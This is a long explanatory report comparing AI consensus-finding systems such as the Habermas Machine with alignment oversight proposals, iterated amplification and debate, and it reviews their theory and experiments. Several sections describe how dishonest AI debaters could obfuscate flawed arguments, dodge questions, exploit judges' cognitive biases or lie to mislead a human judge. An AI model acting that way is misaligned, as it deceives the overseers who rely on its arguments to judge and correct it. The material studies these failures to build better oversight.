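# Do AI consensus-finding systems amplify individual deliberation or only aggregate it?

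## What it would mean to amplify deliberation rather than aggregate opinions

Consensus-finding systems are computer programs that take many people's opinions on a contested question and return statements that many of those people are likely to accept. Researchers built them to help citizens' assemblies, online consultations and other groups find common ground, and some AI developers now use related methods when deciding how their models should behave. Separate work in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, aims to help one person judge questions that are too hard for that person alone. People disagree about whether consensus-finding systems also improve anyone's judgement in this way.

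*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, the best-known consensus-finding system. Researchers at Google DeepMind prepared about 5,500 questions for it, including whether to lower the voting age to 16. Five people each have five minutes to write a private paragraph giving their position and, usually, their reasons. The machine drafts several group statements, the five rank them, and everyone is asked to criticize the winning draft. The machine then drafts revisions, and the five rank those. The whole round takes about 15 minutes. If, in a hypothetical round on the voting age, all five accepted a final text that supported votes at 16 in local elections once schools teach more about politics, what would have improved?

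Revision probably improved the statement. Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first winning one in 64 to 68% of cases. They also preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's by a smaller margin (56% to 44%), though the mediators were not professionals. Participants' acceptance of a statement is harder to interpret. Tessler and colleagues point out that a participant may endorse a statement because the process seemed fair, while still holding a somewhat different view.

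Amplifying deliberation could also mean improving relations within the group. The experiments measured how one-sided each group was by taking the percentage of members on one side of the question minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. This index rose by about eight points on average after mediation. But it measures only positions, and the five people in the example never meet or read one another's paragraphs. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) concede in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this private form of mediation largely lacks the trust and empathy that people can build face to face.

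It is hardest to tell whether anyone now thinks better about the voting age. Participants reported no change of view in 60.3% of cases and said they had moved closer to the group in 30.1%. Yet in 66.6% they chose the final group statement over their own paragraph as the best expression of what they now thought. So in at least roughly a quarter of cases, people must have kept their view but found that the machine's wording expressed it better. A good editor could also improve the wording without anyone thinking further about whether 16-year-olds should vote. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts. If all five participants wrongly believed that no country lets people vote at 16, the statement could repeat the mistake and all five could still accept it.

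### Aggregation, deliberation, amplification and reflection

Aggregation means combining people's existing opinions or rankings into one result by a rule, without improving the reasoning behind them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues compare it to counting the votes in an election. The choice of rule can decide the result. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with seven voters and three options, which here could be voting ages of 16, 17 and 18. Four voters prefer 16 to 17 and 17 to 18. Two put 17 first, then 18, then 16, and one puts 18 first, then 17, then 16. If the option with the most first places wins, the answer is 16. If each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second (the Borda count), the answer changes to 17, by nine points to eight, although nobody has learned anything or reconsidered.

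Deliberation is reasoning towards a well-supported answer by engaging with the relevant reasons. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for moral questions. Political theorists usually mean an exchange of reasons between people, but a person can also weigh reasons alone. A participant's ranking of four draft statements doesn't show whether they deliberated about each one or went by first impressions.

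Amplification means helping a person reach better judgements, by standards they accept, than they could reach alone. The term comes from AI alignment, where its technical definition does not require judgements to improve. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines amplification, written Amp(M), as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. The definition used here requires improvement because access to a model does not guarantee it. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warn that arguments from AI systems could magnify a weak judge's biases as well as extend a strong judge's reasoning.

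Reflecting on values means examining what one cares about and why, and possibly revising it for reasons. Someone who believes that everyone who pays tax should have a vote, but that eight-year-olds should not, has a conflict to resolve, because eight-year-olds pay sales tax when they buy sweets. Reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term, is the state in which a person has adjusted their principles and particular judgements until the two support each other.

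### Two families of systems

Consensus-finding systems differ in what participants have to do. On the online platform Polis, participants vote on one another's short comments, and software picks out the comments that win approval across groups that otherwise disagree. The Habermas Machine writes new text from participants' paragraphs, while a method called generative social choice produces a short list of statements meant to represent a group's views in proportion to how many members hold them. *Habermolt* (2026) says such systems can handle hundreds or thousands of opinions, far more than a human facilitator could, but that participants must still do the reading and writing themselves.

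The alignment proposals address a different problem. People often train AI systems by judging their answers, but this fails when a question is too hard for the person judging, whom alignment researchers call the overseer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, in which the overseer answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, and the model then learns to imitate the assisted answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a human judge picks the winner.

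The two lines of work already overlap on one question. Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask how anyone could check a statement that condenses 1,000 opinions, some of which the machine might have made up. They suggest debate, or splitting the task into parts small enough for a human to check. These methods would help whoever checks the mediator, but a citizen who wrote one of the 1,000 opinions might not understand the voting age issue any better.

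### Four tests for amplification

The four tests below are this report's interpretation of what the researchers promise in their proposals, since none of the alignment papers includes a checklist for judging consensus-finding systems. The researchers might well put things differently.

1. Whose judgement does the system extend?
2. Is the result better by standards that person accepts?
3. Can the person follow and check the steps?
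4. Do further rounds add further gains?

In iterated amplification, the judgement being amplified belongs to one person, who breaks up the problem and decides how to combine the partial answers. Christiano and colleagues stress that nothing outside those decisions defines a good answer. Irving and Askell also write mainly about the values of a single individual, because they consider that case hard enough already. In the voting age example, the judgement could be that of each of the five writers, the five as a group, or a minister who reads their statement afterwards. A system could help the minister a great deal without helping the writers at all, so anyone who claims that it amplifies judgement has to specify whose judgement they mean.

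Standards are harder to define for values than for facts, and the overseer's work usually involves both. A participant might believe that voters should understand what they are voting on. After learning how 16-year-olds do on tests of political knowledge, she might change her answer or keep it for better reasons, and either could be an improvement by her own standard. A change of position is therefore weak evidence of improvement. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues describe someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale of attitudes to immigration after a short exchange with an AI system. The person may have reconsidered, but social influence, tiredness or deference to an interlocutor who seems authoritative could produce the same change.

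Following and checking an argument takes less ability than producing it, and the alignment proposals depend on that difference. Irving and Askell hope that a good judge can follow arguments the judge could never have come up with, testing them for consistency and against facts that a human can check. In the voting-age case, each participant can read and criticise the winning statement but cannot see the other four paragraphs or the machine's predictions of how each member would rank the drafts. Those predictions determine which drafts the group sees, and Revel and Pénigaud call this prediction step uninterpretable. A participant can therefore say whether the result is agreeable but has little means of checking how it was produced.

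The test of further rounds comes from the word "iterated". Christiano and colleagues expect the person with help to be modestly smarter at each stage than the model alone. The model then learns to match that performance, so the next stage starts from a higher level. An encyclopaedia article on turnout among young voters could pass the other three tests but fail this one, because a second reading adds little. Tessler and colleagues ended the Habermas Machine experiments after one round of criticism, and the gain they recorded in that round was in how much people liked the text. They did not test whether further rounds would make anyone a better judge of the question.

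A system that passed the other three tests but failed this last one would still deserve credit as an aid to thinking, since help that works only once is still help. But it would not offer a way to reach questions far beyond its users' unaided grasp, which are the questions the alignment proposals are meant to address.

### Three positions and what depends on them

Writers on these systems take three main positions. Some hold that the systems only aggregate opinions. Palomo Hernández (2025), for example, argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine puts too much weight on agreement and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. Tessler and colleagues maintain that AI mediation helps groups deliberate, because groups became less divided after it but not after members only read and rated one another's views. Revel and Pénigaud find that most existing tools infer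 preferences and aren't meant to transform them. They would start with individual reflection, using an "AI reflector" that prompts people to examine their views before it summarises them.

The dispute matters beyond citizens' assemblies because researchers have proposed group statements as a source of values for AI. Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, presented the predecessor of the Habermas Machine as an alternative to aligning a model with one "generic" user. A later survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lists that work as an alignment method, alongside a project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model.

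Companies have begun to act on public input too, though so far more through surveys than through group statements. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed some of the spec in response. It acknowledged that participants had judged the examples in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and that doing better would take deeper questioning and more time for deliberation.

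That admission touches on an old distinction in the study of public opinion. An ordinary poll records what people say when a pollster asks. The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polls to find out what people would think after they had learned about an issue and discussed it, which he called the considered judgement of the public. A developer who wants to know what users will tolerate next month may need only an ordinary poll, but one who wants a model to act on people's values needs some reason to think that people would give the same answers after reflection. *Justice After Identity* (2026) accordingly treats preferences as evidence for alignment, not as its final standard.

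The difference matters when drafting a constitution for an AI model, a written set of principles that developers train the model to follow. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined (deliberately left open by the drafters). A provision counts as contested only if people still disagree after informed deliberation, so that the disagreement doesn't merely reflect missing information. A survey can show that people disagree about a provision, but the drafters can't know whether it is contested in this sense until someone has helped those people deliberate.

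## How iterated amplification and debate extend one person's judgement

Iterated amplification and debate were designed to train AI systems, not to run citizens' assemblies, so both start from one person and leave groups for later. Both also need some idea of what makes a judgement better when nobody can look up the right answer.

### The answer people would give without their limitations

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell suggest that an aligned AI system's aim could be defined as the answer a person would give if certain limits on their judgement were removed. People's direct answers can be wrong because people have biases, such as favouring members of their own group. They also lack specialist knowledge, such as the medicine and law needed to decide whether an injury counts as medical malpractice. Some questions, such as how best to lay out a city's transit system,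 take more thought than anyone has time for. Irving and Askell imagine a person who has their biases pointed out in a way that helps them avoid those biases, has access to all the knowledge in the world, and has unlimited time to think.

Irving and Askell call this end point reflective equilibrium, although it demands much more than Rawls's version. Someone with few facts and little time could make their principles and judgements consistent and still be badly informed. Irving and Askell also doubt that the idea is well defined for real people, whose moral judgements come from a messy mix of mental processes in which reasoning plays only a limited part.

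The definition concerns one person, and Irving and Askell expect some disagreements between people to remain even after ideal reflection. They set the group case aside for now, but some of their own examples involve a group. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, who decides how much to return. Whether it is right to return half may depend on the community, and a newcomer could not work out the answer by thinking alone.

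Iterated amplification and debate are attempts to get closer to the answer a person would reach with unlimited time and knowledge, using a modest amount of human effort.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues call the person H, for human, and the model X. H receives a question Q that is too hard to answer directly. H writes an easier subquestion, a copy of X answers it, and H reads the answer before writing the next one. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the answers into an answer to Q. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the combined system of H and the copies of X.

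The researchers then train X to give the same answer directly, without H. Alignment researchers call this training step distillation. If Xₙ is the model after n rounds, one round of the loop is:

Xₙ₊₁ = Distill(Amplifyᴴ(Xₙ))

In their implementation, Christiano and colleagues ran the steps in parallel instead of in separate rounds. They also saved H's time by training a second model, H′, to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers. H′ then produced the training data in H's place.

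At the start, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then split a slightly harder question into parts that X already handles, X learns the answer to that question too, and the process repeats. The help doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies of itself that together do 10% better than one. If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of H. If each question is split into three, for example, ten levels of splitting would produce 59,049 small questions at the bottom. Nobody has to read that many answers, because each round of training adds only one level.

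Suppose an overseer wants to decide whether her country should lower the voting age to 16. She might split the question like this, first into three parts and then each part into two:

- Do 16-year-olds understand politics well enough to vote?
  - How do they score on tests of political knowledge, compared with adults?
  - How much does a voter need to know?
- Is it fair to withhold the vote from them?
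  - Which laws affect 16-year-olds directly?
  - Who else lives under those laws without having a vote?
- What would change if they could vote?
  - How many of them would turn out?
  - Would parties change their policies to win them over?

Suppose she learns from the copies of X that 16-year-olds score below the average adult but above a quarter of adults. She still has to judge whether they know enough. She might reason that the country lets every adult vote without a test, so knowing as much as many adults do is sufficient. On fairness, she might learn that foreign residents also live under these laws without a vote, and conclude that fairness alone doesn't settle the matter. At the top level, she weighs the three partial answers and decides in favour. X is then trained on her decision, along with many others, and learns both the facts and how she weighs them. In a later round, she could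 ask X the whole voting-age question as one part of a larger one, such as how to reform the country's elections.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. They divide the comparison into subquestions about usefulness, cost and risk, and breaking down the cost question eventually leads to asking how much people should value savings now over savings later. They point out that combining the answers requires value judgements, which they hope X will learn while it learns to make good decisions.

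That is both the attraction of the method and a danger. Nothing outside the overseer's decisions corrects them, so a hasty judgement about how much a voter needs to know will pass to X, and later answers will rest on it. The method expands the range of questions that a model can answer as the overseer would, but she may learn little herself, since she reads only a few short answers at each step. She can check the steps while she combines them, but the finished model answers in one go, and Christiano and colleagues expect it will often reach its answers in a different way from hers.

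Their 2018 experiments tested whether the loop works at all, on five algorithmic tasks with a hard-coded algorithm in place of the human overseer. In one task, X was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where a given item would end up after up to 64 shuffles. To find an item's position after ten shuffles, the overseer algorithm asked where the item would be after five, and then where an item in that position would be after five more. Another task was finding the shortest path through a network.

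X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. The loop called the decomposing algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, far more than a human overseer could supply. But Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world questions. The tasks also contained no value judgements.

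### Debate

Debate replaces the helpful copies with opponents. In the game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems receive the same question and each states an answer. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge picks the system that made the most useful true statements, and the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, systems that practise against each other should learn that honesty wins.

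"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge would not have thought of the passport but can easily follow the exchange. The exchange covers only one line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, but if both systems are strong, each has chosen the arguments that suit it best, so the result is evidence about the rest of the tree.

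Irving and colleagues support this idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. A computer can solve some problems quickly. Others may be hard to solve, but their solutions are quick to check. A much larger class, PSPACE, contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. In the analogy, a judge who answers questions directly can handle only the first kind of problem, one who checks a proposed answer can handle the second, and one who judges a perfectly played debate can handle any problem in PSPACE.

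Debate can help a judge settle a question too large to check directly, such as how many prime numbers there are below one million. The correct count is 78,498. Suppose a dishonest debater claims 78,500. Its opponent asks for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range and points to a half whose total is wrong. The debater must then split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits, only one number is left, and the judge just has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy. A moral argument may not split as neatly as a range of numbers.

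They also ran an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debating programs saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit, and the other argued for a false digit that it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted better. The judge chose the true digit on 88.9% of the images. When the judge worked from four pixels instead of six, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

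Much of this gain came from making the liar commit to one false digit. When the liar could instead win if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest side won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The experiment shows that evidence chosen by opponents can help a weak judge more than random evidence does. It shows little about persuasion, because the judge had no prior opinions and the debaters could not lie about a pixel. Irving and colleagues also had people play a similar game, arguing over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. They acknowledged that someone could accept this result and still doubt that debate would talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments.

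### What later theory repaired

The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In real systems, the honest debater might need far more computation than it could manage. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limits. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the problem grows. If a model drafted a long legal contract, a person would have to check only a small, fixed number of sentences. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say, in terms close to Irving and Askell's ideal, that two competing systems and a small amount of human judgement can verify a solution that extremely extensive human reflection could verify.

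The debaters must, however, be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check through careful analysis. They can avoid this by arguing about one disputed part at a time, but this creates another problem. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports, from trials with human debaters, that a dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without either side knowing where it is.

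Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a very large number that a test has shown not to be prime but that is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value, and none above it either. The honest debater knows that one of these statements must be false but cannot tell which without factoring the number. They think a judge could see through this trick, but they built less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying, and they believe the problem may limit iterated amplification as well.

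*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial fix. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim and doesn't need to find the flaw. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is wrong. An argument with ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be right, has about a 35% chance of being right as a whole. So if nobody can locate the error, the estimator can express moderate doubt about many steps, and the prover cannot show that any single estimate is unreasonable.

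The drawback is that the system also rejects correct arguments that are unstable. The proof covers honest provers only if their arguments are stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly affect the main claim. An argument about a close moral decision that depends on the exact weight of several considerations might well be unstable. An early version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, but the team has since corrected the error.

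In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down every step of a computation and the other identifies one step as wrong, so the judge checks only that step. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge needs to read 23 bits, 20 to find the disputed step and three to check it. Doubling the length of the computation adds one bit. More generally, they prove that for any problem a debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

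Other assumptions about the debaters can give less reassuring results. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models AI debaters that slightly prefer the human to be wrong, on questions with two possible answers where the truth is slightly easier to argue for. In this model, the debaters all tell the truth when there is an even number of them and all lie when the number is odd.

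Where these theories model human judgement, they treat it as given. The 2023 and 2025 papers represent it as an "oracle" that the debaters and the judge can consult about individual steps. Debate can then use those judgements to answer much larger questions. The theorems do not show that debate improves the individual judgements. This limitation is more serious when the question is how much a voter should know than when it is whether a number is prime.

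### Strong and weak judges

Irving and Askell therefore expect the results to depend on the judge. They warn about weak judges because if a judge welcomes statements that support an existing bias, the systems will learn during training to supply them. A strong judge would drop the bias once someone pointed it out.

Irving and Askell suggest that debate may work only when the judge's ability is above some threshold. Take a judge who thinks teenagers are too reckless to vote. If she is above the threshold, she might reconsider when a debater shows that the same evidence applies to 20-year-olds, but if not, the winning strategy might be to tell her more stories about reckless teenagers. Irving and Askell call the threshold an intuition. They do not know which side of it most people are on, and they note that it could differ from question to question.

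Adding more judges does not remove the difficulty. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If three judges decide independently, their majority is right about 65% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 35% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

### Trials of decomposition with people

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. Experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about each one, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Each claim was either very likely true or very likely false. The experts supported each claim with smaller claims and quotations, and another expert added quotations meant to undermine it. Participants who had not read the review then each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely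 it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. Across 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements, accuracy was 55% for claims alone, 65% with quotations and 69% with an extra layer of smaller claims. With the extra layer, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose its settings for combining the judgements after seeing the data, and other settings lowered accuracy with the extra layer to as little as 55%. Ought also couldn't tell whether the extra layer had made a real difference, although iterated amplification relies on gains from further layers.

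Some true claims failed because their support was spread across a passage and could not be split into short quotations. For example, a reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without ever using the word. People's sense that a policy is unfair may also come from a whole situation, and if so, decomposition would lose some of the support for that judgement.

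A related project asked groups to solve maths problems by passing the work from person to person, and the groups struggled. In *solving math problems by relay*, an observer concluded that little could be learned from the trial, because the problems, the teams or the software could each have caused the difficulty.

### Trials of debate with human judges

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a worse one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very able judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters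 dodged questions, steered attention away from weak points and reinterpreted their earlier statements. The team responded with stricter rules, under which each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim and debaters could question separate copies of an opponent, who could not coordinate their answers. In games between people, teammates stood in for the copies.

Early tests with reading comprehension questions were also discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), researchers gave people limited access to a passage and showed them arguments for two possible answers, along with counter-arguments. The arguments did not help people answer the questions.

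Longer debates did better. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk, describes an experiment in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to debate using quotes from a story that the judges had not read. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of defending the wrong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate can beat consultancy when the judge cannot see the text. It also notes that such comparisons may make consultancy look worse than it is when researchers make the adviser defend an answer it would not have chosen.

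More recent trials use AI debaters and judges with strong opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles, such as claims about how well homemade masks work. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the judge could question them.

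*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, each of whom judged a single case. The claims concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life", and about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. In some experiments, judges answered a question about a related subtopic after the debate. In others, the researchers combined several judges' answers by weighted voting.

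| Trial | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |

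Debate helped in both studies, and a single adviser (a "consultant") did not. Rahman and colleagues' data point to a possible reason, which is that people readily followed one persuasive adviser in either direction, whereas hearing an opponent gave them some protection. About half of the judges who started out right gave up the correct answer when the consultant argued for a false verdict, and about three-quarters of those who started out wrong changed their minds when the consultant was right. Among judges with mainstream views, a correct answer became a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Sceptical judges improved by seven points with debate and five with consultancy, and their final scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

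The gains are real but fairly small. In Carro and colleagues' study, single judges who had just read a debate were right less than 60% of the time on questions with two options, far below the 90% accuracy that the OpenAI team had wanted. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement was not statistically significant. The best result came from weighted voting, so aggregation can add to the effect of debate, at least when there is a correct answer for the votes to converge on.

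Neither study was designed to exploit the judges' weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is a preregistered experiment whose title is its conclusion. The plan was for 400 people to judge one debate each, to test whether anchoring, jargon, fallacies or length would shift verdicts towards the side that used them. This is close to the situation Irving and Askell feared, because systems trained to win debates would have an incentive to learn such tricks.

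### Questions without a known answer

All of these human trials used questions whose answers the researchers already had. Physics puzzles and science claims have correct answers, and Ought's experts had decided in advance which claims about the film reviews were true. The controversy over the COVID-19 claims was about facts. None of the trials asked people to judge a pure question of value, such as how much a voter needs to know. This follows from the method, since Irving and Askell advise starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know, because otherwise nobody could tell whether debate had worked.

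Some experiments have moved closer to questions of value by using AI models in place of people. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models debated questions with no correct answer before judges given a persona. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that suited the judge's persona over the one they had favoured beforehand. They were more persuasive when they defended their own prior position, but in direct comparisons their arguments against it received higher marks for quality. Persuasiveness and rated quality can therefore favour different arguments, and a question of value has no correct answer to show which is the better guide.

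*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tests whether the timing and order of language models' answers affect whom they blame in a dilemma. Three models debated 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models answered either at the same time or in turn, and the order varied. The debates had no human judge whose view of the dilemma could have improved.

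## The case that consensus-finding systems only aggregate

In iterated amplification, a person decides how to combine the partial answers, and in debate, a person decides which side won. In the Habermas Machine, a voting rule selects the text that goes back to the group. The case that consensus-finding systems only aggregate starts from that difference. Its supporters can accept that participants like the statements. They claim that the software finds the text that best fits what people already think, and that no step improves their thinking.

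### How the Habermas Machine picks a statement

The machine Tessler and colleagues describe consists of two language models and a voting rule. The larger model takes the question and everyone's paragraphs and generates 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, a personalised reward model, uses what one participant wrote to predict how much that person would agree with each statement. These predictions determine each person's ranking of the statements, and the voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the rankings to pick a winner. Tessler and colleagues call this a "simulated election" because nobody has voted yet.

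The reward model learned from earlier participants, who had ranked sets of drafts. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four drafts gave six comparisons, and trained the model to give the preferred draft in each pair a higher score. The gap between two scores translates into a probability:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, it is about 73%.

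The machine runs the simulated election several times, and the participants then rank the winning drafts. The Schulze method also picks the winner of this real vote. The revised drafts go through both kinds of election too.

The Schulze method compares drafts two at a time, and a draft that beats every other one head to head wins. Sometimes no draft does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. Near-copies of a draft cannot split the vote under this method, which matters when one model writes all 16 drafts.

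### A vote on three drafts

Suppose the five people from the voting-age example see three drafts. Draft A would lower the voting age to 16 in all elections. Draft B would lower it to 16 in local elections once schools teach more about politics. Draft C would keep it at 18.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | B | A |
| 1 | B | A | C |

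B beats A three to two, because the two people who put C first prefer B to A, as does the fifth person. B also beats C three to two, so it wins even though it is only one person's first choice.

Now suppose the two people who put C first do so because they believe no country lets people vote at 16. They are wrong, since Austria does. If they had ranked the drafts in the same order for a well-researched reason, B would have won by the same margins. The Schulze method uses only the rankings, so the reasons behind them don't affect its result, though they could affect what the group ought to conclude. If one of the two learned about Austria and changed to the order A, B, C, A would beat B three to two and C four to one.

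Whether the whole selection step only aggregates depends on the reward model, which takes people's reasons as input but was trained mainly to predict which drafts they prefer. The training method suggests that a bad reason that predicts someone's ranking is as useful to the model as a good one. However, Tessler and colleagues also trained the model on participants' ratings of how well each draft was argued, regardless of their own opinion, so drafts that people tend to find well argued may score higher. Those ratings cover only the machine's drafts, not the reasons in the participants' own paragraphs.

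### What the designers found

Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from the machine's designers. Tessler and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it does. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write that these showed the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. They also write that the original design deliberately put the fair aggregation of opinions before any evaluation of their substance. They suggest giving participants expert information or coaching as a way to move beyond "merely aggregating opinions".

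A critic can argue from these statements that if an election accounts for most of the machine's success, and the design leaves the substance of opinions aside, then the machine succeeds because it aggregates well. The designers do not draw this conclusion, which goes further than their evidence. The ablations show which part of the machine makes people endorse a text, but endorsement measures how much people like the result, not whether any part of the machine makes them reason better.

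Results from the machine's predecessor also complicate the picture. In the 2022 system, Bakker and colleagues added up predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings. They used a family of formulas from welfare economics, in which u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of n people:

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

α sets how much weight goes to the people who like a draft least. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score in the group. Suppose one draft has predicted scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and another has 5 from everybody. The first draft ranks higher by average score (6 to 5), but the second ranks higher by lowest score (5 to 2).

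Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in participants' ratings when they changed the formula, although the choice matters a lot in theory. The drafts picked by the average already took both majority and minority views into account. The selection step as a whole helped, but less than training the model that wrote the drafts. In a statistical analysis of participants' agreement, adding the selection step had an effect of 0.12. Training the model on statements that people had rated as high quality, rather than just showing it three examples, had an effect of 0.40.

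The later machine used a different voting rule and training data from more people, so both results may be right. But much of the predecessor's gain came from better writing, so it is risky to treat the election as the whole explanation.

The change of rule also addresses one published criticism. Palomo Hernández objects that the Habermas Machine applies a utilitarian idea of fairness, because it maximises the group's average agreement. That is true of the main 2022 model, but the later machine uses only each person's predicted ranking of the drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that adding up scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and may reward people who exaggerate.

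### Other ways to fill in the table

Many of these systems share a structure that Revel and Pénigaud call the will matrix. It is a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and each cell holds that person's view of that statement. The systems differ mainly in how they fill in and combine the cells.

On Polis, participants fill in the cells themselves by voting. The software reduces each person's votes to a few numbers, groups people with similar numbers, and looks for approval shared across the groups. *Habermolt* describes Polis's aim as showing the shape of a disagreement rather than producing a single consensus statement.

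Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, also lets people write opinions and vote on them. Participants don't have time to vote on every opinion, so the system predicts the missing votes, with a reported accuracy of 75 to 80%. It then favours statements that do well across groups defined in advance. Revel and Pénigaud give an example with two American parties. 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second counts as better at bridging the divide because its lowest approval in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first, although most people in both parties do not approve of it. A language model then condenses the chosen statements, experts review the result, and participants vote again.

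*Generative Social Choice* (2023) uses a language model both to predict how much a given person would like a given statement and to write new statements that would suit a given group. The statements on the final list may contradict one another, as long as each group gets its proportional share of the list.

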